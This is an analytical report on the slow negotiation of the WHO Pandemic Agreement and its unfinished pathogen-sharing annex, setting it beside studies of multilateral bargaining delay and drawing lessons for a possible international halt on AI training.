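The WHO Pandemic Agreement sets out how states should prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO had declared COVID-19 an international emergency. No state can sign it yet because negotiators postponed an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products developed from them, and they had still not finished it in November 2026. The same governments amended the existing rules on outbreaks a year before they adopted the agreement, and those amendments are in force. COVID-19 killed millions of people, far more than any other shock considered so far, so the size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how quickly a treaty will follow.

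### From the emergency to the mandate

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert at the time, on 30 January 2020. It then knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. Counting from 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, would shorten the intervals by only 41 days.

Charles Michel, who chaired the meetings of EU heads of government, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. On 30 March 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, and more than twenty leaders, including those of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, published a joint call for a treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign the call.

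In May 2021 the Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and experts that Tedros had set up to review the response to COVID-19, recommended that states adopt a framework convention within six months. Six months later they had only agreed to negotiate. At a special session on 1 December 2021, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members have a seat, created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body to draft "a WHO convention, agreement or other international instrument" (WHO, 2025). This wording let governments support the mandate without committing to a treaty. The EU wanted a treaty, while the United States preferred to amend the existing regulations.

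WHO's member states took 22 months to authorise negotiations, whereas the IAEA's board did so 25 days after Chernobyl. The pandemic was at its worst during those 22 months, and the special session opened days after scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant.

### Three and a half years of drafting

The negotiating body first met on 24 February 2022, without a draft treaty. Its six officers spent most of that year collecting proposals. They published a "zero draft", the first full text, on 1 February 2023, fourteen months after the mandate. In October 2023, seven months before the May 2024 deadline, they replaced it with a new version for governments to negotiate from.

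Governments missed the deadline. The Assembly opened on 27 May 2024 without an agreed text and gave the negotiators up to another year. The opening came 908 days after the mandate, the same number of days that states took to get from the Vienna resolution of 1985 to the Montreal Protocol.

Negotiators settled the text on 16 April 2025 (WHO (2025)). They agreed on 35 articles but put off the details of pathogen sharing. Slovakia then insisted on a vote, which is unusual for an agreement of this kind. In committee, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to *Pandemic Agreement Adopted by Vote; All Eyes on PABS Annex* (2025) by Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. The full World Health Assembly adopted the agreement the next day.

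| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to leaders' joint call | 30 January 2020 | 30 March 2021 | 425 days (14 months) |
| Shock to mandate | 30 January 2020 | 1 December 2021 | 671 days (22 months) |
| Mandate to first session | 1 December 2021 | 24 February 2022 | 85 days (12 weeks) |
| Mandate to zero draft | 1 December 2021 | 1 February 2023 | 427 days (14 months) |
| Mandate to missed deadline | 1 December 2021 | 27 May 2024 | 908 days (2 years 6 months) |
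| Mandate to agreed text, without annex | 1 December 2021 | 16 April 2025 | 1,232 days (3 years 4½ months) |
| Shock to agreed text, without annex | 30 January 2020 | 16 April 2025 | 1,903 days (5 years 2½ months) |
| Shock to adoption | 30 January 2020 | 20 May 2025 | 1,937 days (5 years 4 months) |
| Adoption to end of ninth meeting, annex unfinished | 20 May 2025 | 13 November 2026 | 542 days (18 months) |

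Governments were slow to start talks, but unlike after the *Titanic* and the Cuban Missile Crisis, most of the delay came from disagreement after talks had begun. Only 40 per cent of the time it took to agree on a text passed before the first session.

The negotiation was not especially slow by WHO's standards. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the only earlier treaty the Assembly had adopted under the same article of WHO's constitution, took four years from its mandate in May 1999 to its adoption in May 2003. But states could sign it within weeks of its adoption.

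### What the annex would exchange

The annex concerns pathogen access and benefit-sharing, or PABS. Countries that find a pathogen with pandemic potential would quickly share its genetic sequence and physical samples. In return, they would get a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies develop.

The main text already sets out much of what manufacturers would owe. In a pandemic, each "participating manufacturer" would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of its production of the relevant products as it makes them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. The African countries had wanted a higher share and called this "a positive first step", according to Third World Network. Binding contracts with WHO would commit the manufacturers to these duties. The annex has to settle which companies count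 as participating, what they owe in smaller outbreaks, and whether anyone who wants samples or data must sign a contract first.

Developing countries want the contracts because in 2021, after wealthy countries had bought most of the early vaccine supply, many poorer ones could not vaccinate even their health workers. They also know that reporting a pathogen can harm the country that reports it. When South Africa reported Omicron, other governments banned flights from the region. A government that shares its samples promptly has nothing left to bargain with, so it wants the other side's obligations in writing beforehand.

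Genetic sequences make this much harder to arrange. A laboratory that mails a physical sample knows who receives it, but anyone can copy a sequence from an open database without giving a name. Developers needed only the virus's sequence to begin designing COVID-19 vaccines, which they did within days of its publication in January 2020. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to obtain sequences anonymously. WHO would then have no record of which companies had used the data and would find it hard to ask them for anything in return.

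To prevent this, the African countries have proposed a "federated model" in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that found the pathogen. Before seeing them, a manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement with that country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The EU opposes standard contracts of this kind. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised a "transactional approach". The EU mainly argues that heavy conditions would discourage research and keep companies out of the system. Japan made a similar point when the Assembly adopted the agreement, warning that without industry's support it would be "a castle in the air". The concern is partly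 self-interested, because the EU and Japan have large drug industries. But the problem is real, because countries would receive no share of production from companies that refused to take part.

James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, favours strong obligations on manufacturers but doubts that countries can enforce them by controlling access to pathogens and their sequences. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) points out that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical. He would impose the obligations when a company seeks authorisation for a product or sells it, because governments have real power over manufacturers at that stage. In a speech that Cullinan quotes, Pakistan answered the first objection by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as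 having lawful and traceable access to it under an agreed system.

Love's objection seems strong for a fast-spreading virus, which dozens of countries will have sequenced within weeks. The African model would give its members more leverage at the start of an outbreak, when one country may hold the only samples. However, Love's alternative depends on governments with large drug markets imposing the duty on their own companies, and those governments include the ones resisting it now.

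### The talks since adoption

The Assembly gave the annex to a new working group and asked for a text within a year. The group started without a draft. In its resolution, the Assembly invited states to send their first proposals before the group's second meeting, which took place in September 2025.

By March 2026 the group was running out of time. It added a week to its sixth meeting, from 27 April to 1 May (WHO (2026)), but then conceded that it needed longer and would report to the Assembly of May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if it finished early (WHO (2026)). Every member supported the extension when the Assembly met in May 2026, and several expected to finish by the end of the year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. But the speeches gave little reason to expect that. Pakistan accused some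 members of trying to "hollow out" the article on sharing, and Namibia warned against a text in which countries "shall" share pathogens while manufacturers choose from a list of options.

The seventh meeting, in July, lasted two weeks and ended without consensus. Delegates shortened the draft and discussed the contracts, the laboratory networks and the definition of benefits.

The eighth meeting, in September, dealt with more basic questions. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for Third World Network, reports that delegates agreed to identify dangerous pathogens through both a list and a set of criteria. They disagreed on whether the definition should say "including" or "comprised of" those pathogens. Most developed countries wanted "including", which would leave the scope open. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", so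 that they would know exactly what they had to share.

They also disagreed about timing. Many countries, most of them developed, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, arguing that new viruses found in remote animal populations sometimes pose no immediate danger to people. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a serious outbreak short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines or treatments at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept a duty to share unless it received benefits at the early stages.

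Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership for the ninth meeting, from 2 to 13 November. It again ended without a text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, says that delegates made progress on how to share benefits within a legally binding system, and on the roles of laboratories and other partners. They planned three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027, and kept the target of May 2027. This account of progress is WHO's own, and WHO had described the earlier meetings in much the same terms.

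### Why nobody can sign yet

States can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex (Article 31). The annex is an integral part of the agreement, so a government that signed now would be accepting duties it could not yet read. Slovakia objected on these grounds in May 2025, calling the text "legally incomplete".

The rule probably also reflects distrust. If the main text had entered into force alone, wealthy countries would have gained better surveillance and could have dragged out the talks on benefits. By delaying signature, developing countries kept their leverage. The states that adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 instead let its limits on CFCs enter into force in 1989 and left the question of a fund for poorer countries until 1990. This produced a working treaty much sooner, although India and China stayed out of it at first.

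Once the Assembly adopts the annex, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to enter into force (PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025)). The tobacco convention needed 40 and entered into force 648 days after adoption, which was quick for a global treaty. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long as it did for the tobacco convention, the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the emergency began.

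In its May 2025 resolution, the Assembly urged states to follow the relevant parts of the agreement voluntarily if a new pandemic emergency came before the agreement took effect. This request commits no state, so it is much weaker than the provisional application that nine states promised after Chernobyl.

### The health regulations and the right to opt out

Governments were also negotiating amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which states watch for outbreaks, report them to WHO and limit their own restrictions on travel and trade. The Assembly set up a working group on the amendments in May 2022, and governments proposed more than 300 changes. The Assembly adopted a package of amendments on 1 June 2024, the same day it gave the treaty negotiators more time. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

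The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". They also set up a committee to oversee implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls these improvements significant and says governments worked "until the last hour" to agree on them. The Pandemic Agreement uses the amended regulations' definition of a pandemic emergency.

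WHO's constitution lets the amendments take effect without ratification. A treaty such as the Pandemic Agreement needs a two-thirds majority in the Assembly and binds only the states that then consent to it. Regulations need only a simple majority, and after a notice period they bind every member that has not rejected them or entered reservations by a deadline, even if its government has done nothing.

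Under the regulations as revised in 2005, states had 18 months from WHO's formal notification to reject an amendment, which took effect 24 months after the notification. In 2022 the Assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months. WHO notified its members of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, so they took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

The rule applies only to subjects listed in WHO's constitution, such as quarantine and the safety standards of medicines, and governments accepted it in advance when they joined WHO. A state can also refuse, as the United States did in July 2025, when it rejected the 2024 amendments just before the deadline. A few other states rejected them or delayed their effect.

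The amendments took two years from mandate to adoption, compared with almost three and a half for the Pandemic Agreement. The opt-out rule does not explain this difference, because it only saves time after adoption. The working group was revising an existing text, and it could leave the hardest demands, about sharing vaccines and technology, to the Pandemic Agreement negotiations. The amendments might well have taken longer without those separate negotiations.

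### The earlier revision after SARS

Countries had revised the regulations more extensively after SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, infecting about 8,000 people and killing nearly 800. When the outbreak began, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report the new disease.

The World Health Assembly asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in May 1995, after cholera in Latin America and plague in India, but the work moved slowly. WHO staff circulated a provisional draft in 1998 and tested a system for reporting groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but the system did not work well. WHO issued a global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003 and circulated a complete draft of the regulations in January 2004. Governments first met to negotiate it on 1 November 2004, and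 the Assembly adopted the revised regulations 203 days later, on 23 May 2005. They entered into force on 15 June 2007.

The revised regulations cover any event that might become an international emergency. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event, and WHO may also act on unofficial reports.

| | Regulations revised after SARS | Regulations amended after COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement |
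|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 12 March 2003 | 30 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |
| Mandate | May 1995 | May 2022 | 1 December 2021 |
| Adoption | 23 May 2005 | 1 June 2024 | 20 May 2025, without annex |
| Entry into force | 15 June 2007 | 19 September 2025 | Not yet open for signature |
| Mandate to adoption | 10 years | 2 years | 3 years 5½ months |
| Shock to adoption | 803 days | 1,584 days | 1,937 days |
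| Adoption to entry into force | 753 days | 475 days | Unknown |
| Shock to entry into force | 1,556 days | 2,059 days | Unknown |
| How a state becomes bound | Automatically, unless it objects | Automatically, unless it objects | By ratifying |

Governments adopted new rules about twice as fast after SARS as after COVID-19, although SARS was a much smaller disaster. The eight years of preparation before SARS largely explain this. As with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the shock revived a stalled project. Even with this preparation and no need for ratification, the revised regulations came into force more than four years after SARS.

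### Weighing the explanations for the delay

The conflict over who gets what explains more of the delay than any other factor. The negotiators settled 35 articles in April 2025 but could not settle the part that would move valuable goods from some countries' companies to other countries' patients. The same conflict arose at the World Trade Organization during the pandemic. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked it to suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products, and its members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower measure that covered only vaccines.

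The lack of a prior text delayed the negotiations twice. The treaty negotiators waited fourteen months for a first draft, and the annex negotiators again started without a text in 2025. They did have a model in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which governments adopted in 2011. It was a response to Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sharing bird flu samples with WHO because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the framework, vaccine makers that use WHO's flu samples sign contracts promising WHO a share of their output. But the framework covers only influenza and was designed around physical samples, so it did not resolve how to treat sequence data, which states now dispute. A better draft in 2021 might have saved a year, but it would not have settled that dispute.

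The number of negotiating states does not fully explain how long the agreement took, because almost the same group amended the health regulations in two years. Still, agreeing on a text is harder for WHO's more than 190 members than it was for three delegations in Moscow. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the number of states from that of the subject, and statistical comparisons of many treaties are better suited to doing so.

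Consensus lets each government hold out, and member states chose to use it even though the Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. In the committee vote of May 2025, the agreement needed only 83 votes to pass. Colombia has suggested voting on the disputed parts of the annex. Developing countries would probably win many of these votes, but the countries with large drug companies could then stay out, and the annex would bind few manufacturers. An AI halt would face the same difficulty if a majority of states outvoted the few that train the most advanced systems.

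Fading attention probably contributed to the delay. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, three months after the zero draft appeared, so governments did nearly all the bargaining over the text after the fear had passed. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (September 2026) reported that one of the accord's original architects was worried about further delay. But governments had taken 22 months to agree on a mandate even when attention was at its height. New outbreaks did not lead them to finish the annex quickly either. Spain cited Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks when it urged the Assembly to complete the annex in May 2026, and heads of state and government were still calling for its completion at the UN that autumn.

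The American withdrawal came too late to explain the missed deadline of 2024. President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO in January 2025, and American negotiators left the talks (Taipei Times, 2025). The remaining countries agreed on the text less than three months later. The withdrawal may have helped, because many governments wanted to show that they could still reach a global agreement. Indonesia called the adoption a timely victory for multilateralism. But the American absence makes the annex less valuable, since the United States has some of the largest drug companies. An AI halt would lose much more of its value without the United States, because many of the leading developers are American.

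### Whether haste would have produced a worse text

Some delegations do not regard the delay as a failure. Ramakrishnan reports that several saw "no reason for Parties to rush, given the stakes involved", because each question under discussion in September 2026 was a foundation for the rest. Colombia told the Assembly that more time made sense only if it led to a more balanced result.

This view has some merit. A developing country has the most leverage before it accepts a duty to share pathogens, so a rushed annex would probably have favoured the countries with drug companies. Small delegations also struggle to keep up with fast negotiations, and so do some larger ones. Poland abstained in May 2025 because the talks moved too fast for it to complete its domestic review. The Chernobyl conventions, which experts finished in 26 days, had loose definitions and left out compensation.

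Tedros told the delegates in November 2026 that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that worked and that they could strengthen later. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for this approach, since its parties soon tightened their modest first cuts. But they could tighten them by a majority vote that bound everyone, whereas a developing country that accepted a weak annex would have no assurance that manufacturers would owe more later.

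The argument for patience also depends on no new pandemic arriving in the meantime. If one had begun in 2026, countries would have had the amended regulations but no agreed right to a share of vaccines, the lack of which was the main grievance of 2021. Governments negotiating an AI halt would have less reason to be patient, since developers could keep training stronger systems during the talks.

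## What the statistics on negotiating time show

The Pandemic Agreement involved nearly every government and a dispute over who would get what, and we cannot tell from a single case whether the number of governments or the dispute added more time. By comparing many negotiations, researchers can estimate such effects separately. They have found fairly consistently that talks take longer with more parties, and there is good evidence that ambitious content lengthens them too. None of the studies below measures how a crisis affects the length of a negotiation.

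### Agreements on many subjects

For a long time nobody had the data to make such comparisons. Gilligan and Simonelli wrote in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) that scholars knew very little about what happens while states bargain. They assembled a database of 170 multilateral agreements on several subjects and recorded how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

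In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) timed the negotiation of 168 agreements from the first written proposal to signature. She tested whether the length of talks depended on the number of parties, how long the agreement was meant to last, and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations. Her main finding is that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer, while talks on other subjects took less time.

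The Chernobyl conventions fit the second half of this finding, since the IAEA's staff wrote the drafts that experts finished in 26 days. The result for security may be due more to the subjects of the treaties than to who proposed them, because states too divided to make the first move may leave it to an organisation. If the effect is real, governments that want an AI halt would do better to propose a draft themselves, because rival powers would almost certainly treat a halt as a security matter. The AI policy researcher Oliver Guest has used Simonelli's data to forecast how long an AI agreement would take.

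Measuring negotiating time from the first written proposal can leave out a lot of earlier work. For the Limited Test Ban Treaty, counting from the Anglo-American draft of August 1962 would omit almost four years of talks.

Longer commitments also seem to take longer to negotiate. In theory, states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Negotiators could therefore try to save time by agreeing to a halt for a fixed period, though they would then have to renew it. They might save less time than this difference suggests, because states may choose fixed terms mainly for subjects that are easier to settle anyway.

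### Trade agreements

Trade talks are easier to time than most negotiations because governments usually announce when they start and when they reach a deal. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives and found both announcements for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the two announcements, close to the 30 months that the Montreal Protocol took from mandate to adoption.

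They analysed the figures with a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the "hazard" is the chance that governments reach a deal in a given month if they have not reached one already. The model allows that chance to rise and fall over time in any pattern, and estimates how much each feature of the negotiation multiplies it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

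In this formula, h₀(t) is the baseline chance at time t, each x is a feature such as the number of parties, and each β is the estimated strength of that feature's effect. A negative β means that talks are slower when x is higher.

Moser and Rose's estimates imply that doubling the number of parties to a regional trade negotiation makes a deal about 36 per cent less likely in any given month, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to just under a half. They estimated a coefficient (β) of −0.642 on the natural logarithm of the number of parties, and 2 to the power of −0.642 is about 0.64. If the baseline chance of a deal stayed the same throughout, talks with twice as many parties would last about 56 per cent longer. Extending this arithmetic to 190 states would be unwise, because regional trade agreements have far fewer parties.

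Distance mattered about as much. When the parties came from more than one world region, the monthly chance of a deal was half as large. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished somewhat sooner. Population, differences in income, and the amount the partners exported to each other had no measurable effect. The last result is surprising, since countries with more trade at stake might be expected to hurry.

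*Seal the Deal* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2018) looked at what the parties were negotiating about in 198 trade talks since 1990. The median time from the start of talks to signature was about 645 days, or 21 months. But India and Sri Lanka signed after only 26 days in 1998, while South Korea and Australia took nearly fourteen years.

Lechner and Wüthrich broke each trade agreement down into 152 yes-or-no features, such as whether it opened education services to foreign companies. They treated everything a country had accepted in earlier agreements as its opening position. They measured a new agreement's ambition as, roughly, the share of features on which it went beyond those earlier commitments. Partners whose past agreements were completely different negotiated about 145 days longer than partners with an average difference. An increase of ten percentage points in ambition added about 279 days,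 but only among democracies. Lechner and Wüthrich attribute this to voters, who can punish leaders for unfamiliar commitments. Investment, services and intellectual property caused the most delay.

The result for opening positions is less secure than the one for ambition. An earlier draft, *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016), also based on 198 negotiations, found that different opening positions made countries less likely to start talks but did not make the talks longer. Ambition slowed democracies in both versions.

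No treaty yet limits the training of AI systems, so nearly every commitment in a halt would count as new by this measure. That suggests the talks would be slow. However, the voters in these studies were mostly wary of foreign competition, and voters frightened by an AI disaster might push their leaders to agree sooner.

The global trade rounds suggest what happens when the number of parties becomes very large. Governments held them first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and later in the World Trade Organization. These are the figures that Moser and Rose give:

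| Round | Dates | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April to October 1947 | 23 | 6 months |
| Annecy | April to August 1949 | 13 | 4 months |
| Torquay | September 1950 to April 1951 | 38 | 7 months |
| Geneva II | January 1955 to May 1956 | 26 | 16 months |
| Dillon | September 1960 to July 1962 | 26 | 22 months |
| Kennedy | May 1964 to June 1967 | 62 | 37 months |
| Tokyo | September 1973 to November 1979 | 102 | 74 months |
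| Uruguay | September 1986 to April 1994 | 123 | 91 months |
| Doha | From November 2001 | 153 | Over 123 months by 2012, unfinished |

The Doha Round never produced the comprehensive agreement it was meant to. A dissertation chapter, *Bargaining Delay in Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, describes it as effectively suspended after about sixteen years.

Moser and Rose say that rounds grew consistently longer as the number of participants rose, which slightly overstates the pattern. At Torquay, 38 countries finished in seven months, but a few years later 26 countries took 16 months. The dates are also open to dispute. In a shorter article about their research, Moser and Rose reproduce another table, in which the first round took eight months and the Dillon Round took ten instead of 22. Still, both tables show that the last three completed rounds took much longer than the early ones. The later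 rounds also covered harder subjects, such as services and intellectual property in the Uruguay Round, so nine rounds cannot show how much of the delay came from the number of participants alone.

### Why unanimity and long gaps slow talks

Having more parties does not necessarily cause more delay. In the standard game-theory model of group bargaining, the players agree at once, regardless of how many there are or which voting rule they use. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, added one realistic feature to this model and found long delays only when agreement had to be unanimous.

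In their version, several players have to divide a fixed sum, which is worth less to them the longer they wait. Before each round, any player can publicly commit to rejecting any share below some minimum, much as a government might announce a red line. Each commitment has a fixed chance of failing, for instance because the player finds a loophole. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, they start again in the next round.

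Under unanimity, nobody can leave out a player who demands too much, so players can gain by committing to large demands. When several do this, their demands add up to more than there is to share, and they can agree only after enough of the commitments have failed. For example, one of three players might make a proposal to two others who have both made aggressive commitments. If each commitment holds half the time, both will hold in one round out of four, and that round will end without a deal. Expected delay grows with the number of players because more commitments may have to fail at once.

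In the model, requiring agreement from all but one member, instead of from everyone, is enough to remove the delay. A player who makes an extreme demand then risks being left out, so nobody makes one. The published version, *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025), also identifies unanimity as the inefficient rule.

Long gaps between sessions can make the problem worse. A failed round delays the talks by two weeks if delegates meet fortnightly, but by six months if they meet twice a year. When one party's commitment holds, a long gap also makes the other parties readier to give in, since refusing means a long wait. This probably makes commitments more tempting. After a crisis, governments could shorten the gaps more easily than reduce the number of states or change the voting rule. The Moscow negotiators of 1963 met almost daily, whereas the WHO working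 group on the pathogen annex left about two months between its meetings of July, September and November 2026.

Laboratory experiments support much of this. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had volunteers divide money under majority rule and under unanimity. Under unanimity, people rejected more offers and groups lost more to delay. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity added delay in small and large groups alike, but no more in the large ones. This conflicts with the theory, in which group size causes delay only under unanimity. Larger groups seem to take longer to agree even when a majority can decide.

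Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* uses a computer simulation instead. The simulated governments move towards others with similar views until their group is large enough to block a decision. With 27 members and 20 votes needed to pass a law, eight governments can do so. Talks lasted longer when there were more negotiators and when negotiators were more patient, but the spread of their opinions made little difference. That last result is in tension with research on real EU laws, which Häge says agrees that diverging preferences lengthen decisions. He says this research also agrees that majority voting shortens them.

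Impatience in this simulation includes deadlines and a shared sense of urgency, so it is the closest these models come to the effect of a crisis. But Häge sets the level of impatience at the start and assumes that impatient negotiators are more likely to give way. The simulation therefore shows how urgency could shorten talks, but provides no evidence of how much it shortens them among real governments.

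States have sometimes avoided the need for unanimity by moving talks to another forum. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2007, a group of governments left a UN forum that worked by consensus to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but they do not include the United States, Russia or China. Bargaining models in which a majority decides for everyone leave this problem out, because the losers of a vote in those models are bound by the result, while states can refuse to join a treaty.

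Quick agreement can also be a mistake. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) reports an experiment in which the sum to be shared could grow later. Groups that decided by majority sometimes settled too early, and requiring unanimity helped prevent this. States would face a similar choice about whether to wait if evidence likely to arrive soon would let them write a much better treaty.

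### After signature

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines why some states sign a treaty but never ratify it, using data on 128 arms control agreements. The data come from the *AMC Data* project at the Alva Myrdal Centre, part of Uppsala University in Sweden. The team was one of more than twenty that spent two days in April 2026 analysing the project's data for lessons about AI.

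The number of verification mechanisms in a treaty had no statistically significant effect on this "ratification gap", nor did whether the treaty had procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, so the data don't support the fear that strict inspection discourages states from ratifying. But the states most afraid of inspection may never have signed, in which case the gap would not include them.

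The gaps between signing and ratifying were concentrated in a few treaties. They reached 28 per cent of signatories for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. Because so few treaties had large gaps, the analysis could easily miss a real effect of treaty design. Some of the figures also look out of date. The database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that UN records now show 25 out of 143, or about 17 per cent.

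Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the more likely explanation, citing the two-thirds majority needed in the US Senate and changes of government between signature and ratification. They base this on individual cases and earlier research, since their own data do not cover domestic politics. They also measured how many states failed to ratify, not how long the others took. A halt could fail even if the United States or China were the only state that did not ratify.

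### What the figures leave out

Nearly all these studies start from lists of completed agreements. Hazard models can include talks that are still going on or have collapsed, but Moser and Rose had data only on signed agreements. Their average of 28 months therefore covers only successful talks, and a government opening new talks cannot know that they will succeed.

*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) uses press releases, archived websites and leaked cables to trace every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020, including those that failed. It counts a negotiation as failed if the parties had not met for eighteen months and had no plans to meet in the next twelve. Forty-six per cent failed, after a combined total of at least 161 years of talks. The rate for an AI halt could be quite different, but these two experienced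 governments failed almost half the time even though they had plenty of earlier treaties to copy.

Many of these failed talks began after a shock. The American failures came largely from the ambitious programme that President George W. Bush launched after the attacks of September 2001, and Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, stepped up trade talks after the financial crisis of 2008. Konken attributes the failures mostly to changes of leader and to countries having less to lose without an agreement, because they already had many others. She does not compare these talks with similar ones that didn't follow a shock, so her data cannot show whether the shocks helped or hurt. The data do show that leaders can start negotiations in response to a crisis and leave office before finishing them.

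The studies also measure from different starting points, and none of them includes the work done before a proposal or an announcement. Few of the agreements followed a shock. Most of the trade deals were routine, with no emergency to hurry the governments or danger that grew during the talks.

To isolate the effect of a crisis, a researcher would need to compare negotiations that began after a shock with others that did not, matched for subject, number of parties and prior text. The sample would also need to include shocks after which no talks began. In arms control, Wan and colleagues come closest to addressing the question. They argue that states built the most durable verification when they had much to lose from undetected cheating, but they infer this from when the agreements were made and do not test it against other explanations. By their count, states concluded seventeen agreements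 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

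## Why some negotiations after a crisis were fast and others slow

Governments agreed on a binding plan for Syria's chemical weapons 15 days after talks opened. WHO's members took more than three years to get from a negotiating mandate to the main text of the Pandemic Agreement. The table compares the earlier cases. Where states made no formal decision to negotiate, the table uses the nearest equivalent: the American resolution of June 1912, Kennedy's announcement of June 1963 and the opening of the Geneva talks on Syria.

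| Case | Shock to mandate | Mandate to text | Text to entry into force | Negotiating parties | Prior text | Hardest issue left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at sea, 1914 | 74 days | 571 days | 527 days (planned) | 13 | Little | Compulsory shipping lanes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 225 days | 45 days | 77 days | 3 | Draft of August 1962 | Underground tests |
| Montreal Protocol | Mandate came 55 days before the shock | 908 days | 473 days | 24 and the EC | Framework convention without limits | Fund for poorer countries |
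| Chernobyl conventions | 25 days | 86 days | 73 and 195 days | 62 | IAEA guidelines and staff drafts | Reactor safety, compensation |
| Terrorist financing, 2001 | No separate mandate | 17 days from the shock | None needed | 15 | Convention of 1999 | Definition of terrorism |
| Syria, 2013 | 22 days | 15 days | None needed | 2 main powers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Who fired the rockets |
| Health regulations after SARS | Mandate came almost 8 years before the shock | 10 years | 753 days | WHO's members | Old regulations, 1998 draft | None obvious |
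| Health regulations after COVID-19 | About 28 months | 2 years | 475 days | WHO's members | Existing regulations | Sharing vaccines and technology |
| Pandemic Agreement | 671 days | 1,232 days, without annex | Not yet open for signature | WHO's members | None | Pathogen sharing, moved to an annex |

For 1914 and 1987, the table counts only the first signatories, though other governments also sent representatives to Montreal. In the four fastest negotiations (Syria, terrorist financing, the test ban and Chernobyl), governments had plenty of text before they met and left out something that would have divided them. These two features may explain the speed, but two more cases complicate that explanation.

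### The hijacking convention of 1970

In early September 1970, members of a Palestinian group seized four airliners and diverted three of them to Dawson's Field, an airstrip in the Jordanian desert. They held the passengers to bargain for the release of prisoners. About a hundred days later, states meeting in The Hague adopted a convention that obliges parties to extradite hijackers or refer them for prosecution. The hijackings did not bring the conference forward, although the short interval makes the convention look like one of the fastest treaties ever made.

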